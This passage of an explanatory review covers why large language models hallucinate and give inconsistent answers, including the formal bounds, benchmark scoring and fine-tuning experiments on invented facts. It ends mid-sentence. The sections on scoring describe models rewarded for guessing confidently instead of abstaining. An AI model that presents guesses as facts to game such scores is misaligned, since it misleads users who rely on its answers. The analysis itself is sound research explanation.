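# Hallucination and inconsistency in large language models: why they arise and how well fine-tuning reduces them

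## What hallucination and inconsistency are and how they are measured

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. They also give contradictory answers when someone rewords, negates or reverses a question, which is called inconsistency. Developers try to reduce both by fine-tuning, which means training a model further after its first and largest round of training. How well fine-tuning can work depends on why the errors arise, which researchers still dispute.

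### Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The model must also present the statement as fact, so an invented birthday in a short story a user requested is not a hallucination. A spelling mistake is a different kind of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

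Unfaithfulness to a supplied document is a different error. A summary is faithful if it agrees with the article it summarizes, even if the article is wrong. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary claims that the FDA rejected it. Older research used "hallucination" mainly for this kind of error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination and keeps "factuality" for agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "hallucination" for both errors, which it calls factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

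*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition, under which an answer is a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or with a document the user supplies. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. If a user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the document says they took place, *HalluLens* does count "Paris" as a hallucination, because the answer, though true, contradicts the document. OpenAI's definition would count the first answer as a hallucination but not the second. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the test uses.

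### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name DEEPSEEK may reach the network as D, EEP, SEE and K, which helps explain why some models miscount its letters. The network then turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about the token's position.

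Each layer updates these lists in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out:

new list = old list + attention update + feed-forward update

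After many layers, the list of numbers at the last position contains information from all the text before it. A representation is a pattern of such numbers that stands for a word, an entity or a fact.

The network uses the final list to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that only three tokens matter, and "March" scores 2, "June" 1 and "July" 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. A random draw would produce "June" about one time in four. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. At 0.5, the probability of "March" rises to 87%, and at zero the program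 always takes the top token. Unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or a database, no step checks the output against a record of facts.

### What each training stage changes

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine every step above. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training algorithm minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This value is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%, so training moves the weights towards values that make the text more likely. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining still gives the model most of its factual knowledge, because the model needs such knowledge to predict, for example, "Paris" after "the capital of France is".

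All training after pretraining is fine-tuning, which many authors call post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculations as pretraining but applies them to example answers, which the model learns to reproduce. It is called instruction tuning when the examples pair varied instructions with good responses and the aim is a general assistant. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, as a web page might, while an instruction-tuned model answers it.

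Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it needs no example answers. A grader scores each answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader may be a program that checks results or a second model trained on human ratings. What the model learns depends on what the grader rewards. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than declining to guess earns.

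Developers can use either method specifically to improve consistency or factuality. Consistency tuning rewards agreement between answers to related questions, through the training objective or the choice of data. Factuality tuning rewards true statements or penalizes false ones. Any fine-tuning can also cause factual forgetting, in which the model stops giving correct answers that it gave before.

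### Calibration and abstention

A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, and it is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answers, for example if it gives its answers 25% confidence and is right a quarter of the time. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

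Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". It is the reason why the hallucination rate is not simply the reverse of accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one right answer each, OpenAI reported these results for two of its models:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

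Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The gap in error rates is much smaller when only attempted answers are counted, at 54% and 76%.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Inconsistency involves at least two answers, while a hallucination can occur in just one. Answers are inconsistent if they cannot all be true, or if they differ even though the questions mean the same thing. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, so it helps to distinguish what different tests measure.

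The simplest test of consistency is to repeat a question unchanged. The three different birthdays in Kalai's example show inconsistency between repeated samples. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, measure it by asking a question five times and dividing the number of distinct answers by five. This variation comes mainly from sampling tokens at random, and Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature inflates it by making the model produce tokens it would normally avoid.

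Other tests check whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, use sentences with a gap, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on …" and "Seinfeld premiered on …". A model that fills in NBC for one and ABC for the other is inconsistent. The test works only where a single answer is possible. Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece, for example, so a model asked to name a country that borders Greece could give a different one each time without contradicting itself.

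A model's answer should flip when a question is negated. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case where Meta's LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" Similarly, the probabilities a model assigns to a statement and its negation should add up to one. Testers have to word these questions carefully, because "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like an invitation to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore also includes the more neutral pair "Is it true that …?" and "Is it false that …?"

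A model contradicts itself if it accepts "a cat is a mammal" and "all mammals have fur" but denies that a cat has fur, because the first two statements entail the third. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) scores such a case only if the model accepts both the premise and the rule, since a model that rejects the rule can deny the conclusion without contradicting itself.

A model can answer a question correctly but fail when asked for the same fact in reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The model could make the inference when the prompt stated the fact, so an inability to reason from one direction to the other does not explain the failure. The model's two answers conflict if it denies that Tom Cruise is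 her son, but if it abstains on the reverse question, strictly speaking it leaves a gap without contradicting itself.

A model can also reject an answer that it gave itself. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8" and then called "7+8=15" false. A model that approved everything would seem consistent if it judged only its own answers, so Li and colleagues mix in answers that it should reject. Ahn and Yin found that two judgments can also conflict. GPT-4 picked option C as the correct solution to an arithmetic problem, then included C when asked for the incorrect ones.

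### Turning answers into a consistency rate

The consistency rate is the share of related question pairs or sets on which the answers agree as they should, and 100% minus this is the inconsistency rate. For paraphrases, Elazar and colleagues compare every wording with every other. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

consistency rate = agreeing pairs ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose a model answers four paraphrases of a question with A, A, A and B. The four answers form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. The three A answers make 3 agreeing pairs, and B makes a conflicting pair with each A. The consistency rate is therefore 3/6, or 50%, even though three quarters of the answers are the same.

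Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, score more strictly. They group questions into families of five, one original and four reformulations, and count a family as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly. An all-or-nothing score like this would give the A, A, A, B example zero. It also counts a family as inconsistent when the model is consistently wrong, so it mixes consistency with accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. If errors occurred independently in every version at the rate of the original questions, about 95% of the families would pass, so having five chances to fail does not explain the drop.

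The pairwise formula, by contrast, does not depend on which answer is correct. In the example, either A or B may be right. The table shows the possibilities for two paraphrases of a question asking which network first aired *Seinfeld* (the correct answer is NBC).

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers agree** | NBC, NBC: consistent and right | ABC, ABC: consistent and wrong |
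| **Answers conflict** | NBC, ABC: one error | ABC, NBC: one error; ABC, CBS: two errors |

Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that illustrates the top right cell. It ignores the question's subject and always outputs the most common answer for the type of fact, which makes it 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Real models also make consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in all 15 further random samples. Agreement between answers therefore doesn't prove that they are correct, but disagreement does prove that some are wrong when a question has only one right answer. If the largest group of matching answers among n has m members, at least n − m answers are wrong. For Kalai's birthdays, that means at least two of the three answers are wrong, whatever the true date is. A model that always abstained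 would score perfectly on consistency and never hallucinate, so consistency and hallucination rates should each be reported with accuracy and abstention rates.

### The dispute over causes

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors originate in the statistics of pretraining and persist because graders reward guessing, so fine-tuning can reinforce hallucination but can reduce it once the scoring stops penalizing abstention. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding failures, where the model never stored a fact, from recall failures, where it stored the fact but cannot produce it under some conditions, and attributes many errors to recall failures. Encoding failures call for more or better pretraining, but fine-tuning might repair recall failures by making stored facts easier to reach. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*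 (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training splits one concept into disconnected pieces, each active in different contexts. If language models store facts in such pieces, tied to particular wordings, fine-tuning on one wording could correct one piece and leave the rest unchanged. This remains a hypothesis for language models, because the paper's evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single image.

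## What mathematical proofs say about why models err

The claim that hallucinations originate in the statistics of pretraining rests on a 2025 proof by Kalai and colleagues. They showed that a pretrained model generates errors wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, provided that its probabilities match the training text in one modest respect. They assumed that the training text contains no falsehoods, so the errors they derive do not come from copying mistakes in it. Real training text contains mistakes, and they expect these to raise error rates further.

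### Generating statements and judging them

The proof links generating a statement to judging whether a statement is valid, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text and are therefore valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can sort this pile without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

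err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | the probability that a statement the model generates is an error |
| err_iiv | the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly |
| \|V\|, \|E\| | the number of plausible statements that are valid, and the number that are errors |
| δ | the difference between the share of the model's own statements that lie above the 1/\|E\| threshold and the share of the training text that does |

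The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error that the model misclassifies as valid has a probability above 1/|E| when the model generates text, but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. A valid statement that the model misclassifies as an error has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all such statements together have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. They may still make up a large share of the training text. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability on text at or below the 1/|E| threshold as the training text does. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors account for the rest.

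Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and a model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is right for the 364 false dates and wrong for the true one, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

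Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the probabilities above the threshold added up to too little, raising them all by the same small proportion and rescaling the total to one would improve the model's predictions of the training text, so training would make that adjustment in any model flexible enough for it. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. It means that the model's probabilities match the training text in this limited way, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Even the model that knows nothing about the birthday is calibrated in this sense. The argument does not depend on transformers or on producing text one token at a time.

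### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied these first and called them arbitrary facts. Their example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and when. A model that predicts text well will assign high probability to many such sentences, but nearly all the ones it made up would be false. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, which it can derive from rules it has learned, such as that 572 is less than 120,523.

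How often a model must guess depends on how many arbitrary facts its training text lacks. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of missing facts from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and those of two obscure people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, a singleton rate of 20%, so the chance that the next birthday mentioned belongs to someone new is also about 20%. A model trained on this text has no information about that person's birthday, so any date it gives is a guess.

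Kalai and colleagues turned this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability, whatever algorithm trains the model:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact guarantee is lower and depends on N. With δ at zero, it is 18.9% for a billion examples and 7.7% for a million.

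A model can memorize the birthdays of people mentioned once and answer those questions correctly. Its errors fall on people it has never seen, and the singleton rate estimates how many questions concern them. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorizes every answer in the data and guesses at random on all other questions. It is calibrated in their sense, and its error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

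Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate guessing. Their algorithm copies the rate of "I don't know" responses to each question in the text, whether or not it has seen the answer. If that rate is 10% for a question whose answer it has never seen, it guesses the other 90% of the time.

The theorem assumes that each answer is random, with every option equally likely and no connection between one question and another. Birthdays come close to this, but native languages don't, because a person's name often gives a clue that a model could use to do better than the bound. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one fixed wording and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these last two assumptions fail.

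More data may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. But their theory does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text, and their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references.

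### Patterns that a model cannot fit

Models also make errors where a pattern exists but the model cannot represent it. For a family of models G, Kalai and colleagues define opt(G) as the lowest misclassification rate that any member of the family can reach on Is-It-Valid. If each question has exactly one right answer, no option to abstain and at least C possible answers, then

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

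This version has no δ, so it holds whether or not the model is calibrated. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model predicts the next word identically for both. If it chooses "her" 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time for the woman and 30% for the man, an average of 50%. The formula gives the same result, since C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2. No amount of training text would help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words could solve the problem easily.

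Letter counting is a modern example. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the name letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that V3's errors came from a poor fit to the task, not from missing facts. Poor fit may also explain invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, points out that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text.

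Some questions are too hard for any model of practical size to answer reliably. A model asked to decrypt a message without the key can only guess or abstain, because a secure cipher by definition leaves no efficient way to recognize the right answer. Models can also err on unusual questions that require no rare facts. For example, a model may get wrong whether a pound of feathers weighs more than a pound of lead if it has seldom seen that question.

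### Why scoring rewards guessing

These bounds apply to models straight after pretraining. Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues give a second argument for why hallucinations persist. Most tests of language models give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

They examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which other language models grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

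Guessing undoubtedly maximizes such scores, but the claim that the scores shape the models has weaker support. Kalai and colleagues show that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same tests, which suggests that developers care about them. They did not measure how much this affects training, or whether models hallucinate less when developers use other scores to choose between them.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability q of being right,

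average score = q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A guess held at 40% confidence then has the following value:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the usual practice. The first is to tell the model the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is harsh and a bold model scores best when it is mild. If the question includes the penalty, the best policy is always to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold set by that penalty and otherwise abstain. The second change is to put these thresholds into the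 mainstream tests that developers already report, because separate hallucination tests attract little attention.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the method raised all four models' average scores, in Gemini's case from 0.46 to 0.55.

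The experiment supports penalties more clearly than it supports announcing them. The method also raised every model's score when the same penalty applied but was not announced, with Gemini's rising from 0.43 to 0.52. It raised scores slightly even when the announced penalty was zero, but for that condition the researchers had changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Announcing a penalty did not by itself make the models cautious enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom state a threshold in real conversations, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

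### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, draw a broader conclusion from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can do in principle. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a ground-truth function, which assigns a correct output to every input. They show that no model can learn every function that a computer can compute, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate.

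According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the proof's main technique is diagonalization. In outline, the proof starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number outputs, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. The architecture and training data make no difference, because the argument uses only the fact that each model is a computer program.

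The taxonomy concludes that models need outside help, such as document retrieval or human review. The theorem only partly supports this, because a model combined with a fixed database is also a computer program, and the same argument applies to the combination.

One reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues' theorem still covers this system, but only because their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground-truth function gives a different answer. OpenAI's definition does not count abstaining as a hallucination.

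The 2025 bound allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, because abstaining can raise δ. Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always abstains never errs, but all of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 10% of the training text, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls just below zero. A model that does not hallucinate must therefore depart from the statistics of its training text, and fine-tuning can make it do so. Kalai and Vempala drew the same conclusion in 2023 and wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

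*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that unavoidable errors can still be rare. Diagonalization shows that there is a question the model answers wrongly, but not that anyone will ask it. Suppose users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that failed on every question after the thirtieth would be wrong on infinitely many questions but err less than once in a billion uses. This argument works against Xu and colleagues but not against the singleton bound, which already concerns how often errors occur. That rate falls only if the model abstains more or the training text covers more of the facts that users ask about.

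### Avoiding errors at the cost of breadth

A model could also avoid errors by producing only a narrow range of safe statements. Another group of proofs is about how much of the valid range it must give up to do so. These proofs build on Kleinberg and Mullainathan's 2024 work on "generation in the limit". In that setting, a language is a set of valid strings, and a generator receives examples from one language on a known list, without being told which one. It succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only new strings that belong to the language.

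Suppose the candidate languages are the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8, of 16 and so on, and the examples so far are 16, 48 and 80. The number 96 is a safe output because it belongs to every candidate that contains these examples. The number 6 is valid only if the language is the multiples of 2. A generator that outputs only multiples of 16 avoids errors but may miss most of the language. Adding other even numbers can cover more of the language but risks errors. In this example, a generator could eventually identify the language from further examples.

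Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every countable list of languages. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, however, their algorithm starts out with broad but partly invalid output and later sacrifices breadth to avoid errors. That paper defines breadth as covering all the unseen examples of the language, with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. Kalai and colleagues summarize the resulting theorems: for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either generate invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. (This literature calls a generator "consistent" if its output is valid, which has nothing to do with agreement between answers.)

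*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a generator some rate of errors and requires it to cover only some share of the language. For every combination of the two, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve exactly that combination and nothing stricter. The paper leaves open when accepting more errors lets a generator cover more of the language. Most of this research also ignores how much computation generation requires, so it does not establish where the trade-off lies for a model of realistic size.

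### Truth, wording and storage

The proofs depend on simplified ideas of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines facts by what the source of the training text could contain, not by what statements mean. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 paper, which allows valid statements that the training text could never contain. That paper still assumes that someone has sorted every plausible statement into valid or invalid. It counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout, and it does not account for an answer that is right under one reading of an ambiguous question and wrong under another.

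The proofs explain only one kind of inconsistency, in which a model gives different answers to the same question. The algorithm behind the singleton result picks a birthday at random when given an unfamiliar name, so two attempts would agree only once in 365 times. This fits the three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday. The theorem allows only one wording per fact, so it can't explain why answers change when a question is reworded. It also assumes that the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another, so it can't represent the failure on reversed questions that Berglund and colleagues found.

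The proofs also use only the probabilities of a model's outputs, not its internal workings. An encoding failure and a recall failure can both leave the true birthday with the same low probability, and the bound is the same in either case. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments that control what a model learns or examine what it has stored.

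## Experiments that teach models new facts

Researchers can control what a model learns by training it on invented facts. They then know how often each fact appeared in the training text and in what words, and that the model could not have learned it anywhere else.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) summarizes earlier research on how a transformer recalls a fact about a person. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name into one representation at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then work like a lookup table, with that representation as the key and the facts about the person as the values. A late attention layer selects the requested fact and moves it to the position where the model must produce it. This works only if the name alone is enough to retrieve the fact.

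### Facts tied to one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, always listing the attributes in the same order and using the person's name only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

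The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, and they could answer the questions they had trained on. Yet they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. A larger model that had read every biography 1,350 times did no better. What helped was more variety in the pretraining text:

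| Pretraining text about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, worded differently, in the same order | 41% |
| One biography, its sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five biographies, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal representations as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding details instead of to the person's name. It had learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only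 the name. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as it had processed the person's name. The birth date also fits this explanation. It always came right after the name, and models trained on single biographies recalled it better than any other attribute, at 33%.

These errors are recall failures, because the model had stored the facts and could produce them when given the start of the biography. Fine-tuning did not fix these errors, so it can make a stored fact easier to recall only if pretraining stored the fact in a suitable form. The result also suggests one cause of inconsistency, since a model may produce a fact in response to one wording but not another.

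Real training text is more varied than these single biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. Adding the questions during pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies. The failure is therefore probably milder in commercial models than in this experiment, and probably affects mainly facts that appear rarely and in similar words.

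### Facts tied to one direction

The failure on reversed questions, which Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse, has a similar cause. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then gave these shares of correct answers:

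| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name. A model could also score near zero despite having partly learned a fact, so Berglund and colleagues checked whether it gave the right name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. They found no detectable difference. Larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

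Berglund and colleagues tentatively attribute this failure to training in only one direction. When a model trains on "A is B", the update improves its prediction of B after A and may add information about B to the representation of A. The update does not train the model to predict A from B, so they suggest that the representation of B stays unchanged. They report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, so it is not limited to fine-tuning.

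The evidence from real facts is less direct. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the children, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such fine-tuning, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

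Later research shows that the failure depends on how developers train a model. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" would become "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare in a collection of any size, and a rare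 fact may appear in only one direction.

### Confident errors about unseen people

Those experiments concern facts that the model has read, but Zucchet and colleagues also examined how a model responds to people it has never read about. They trained transformers with 44 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, on invented biographies with varied wording. They tested each person's facts in sentences that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorized text.

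Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each birthplace, university or employer was, which happened quickly. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that had these frequencies but no information about any individual. Finally, it began to learn facts about particular people. The flat phase lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. During this phase, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name to their attributes. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the flat phase disappeared.

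Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" for overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training text. They found that these errors appeared at the same time as the model began to learn facts about people who were in it. For a person it has never seen, a model should predict the overall frequencies. If there are 100 equally common universities, it should give each a probability of 1%, for an average loss (the −log p that training minimizes) of 4.6. If it instead gives one university 90% and divides the rest equally, its average loss on unseen people rises to about 6.8, because most of them attended a different university.

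This goes beyond the singleton proof, which implies that models will guess wrongly about unseen people but not that they will be overconfident in those guesses. On average, the models were still less confident about unseen people than about people in their training data, so their confidence gave some indication of which facts they had learned.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and the damage was greater with more new people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause this collapse. Mixing the original biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network with no attention layers behaved similarly, so the damage probably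 occurs in the feed-forward layers.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning data for real products can also contain facts that are new to the model, because people or other models write the example answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect on Google's PaLM 2-S. They used questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They first had to estimate which answers the model knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each of which included four solved examples. For each prompt they collected one answer at temperature zero and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions into four categories:

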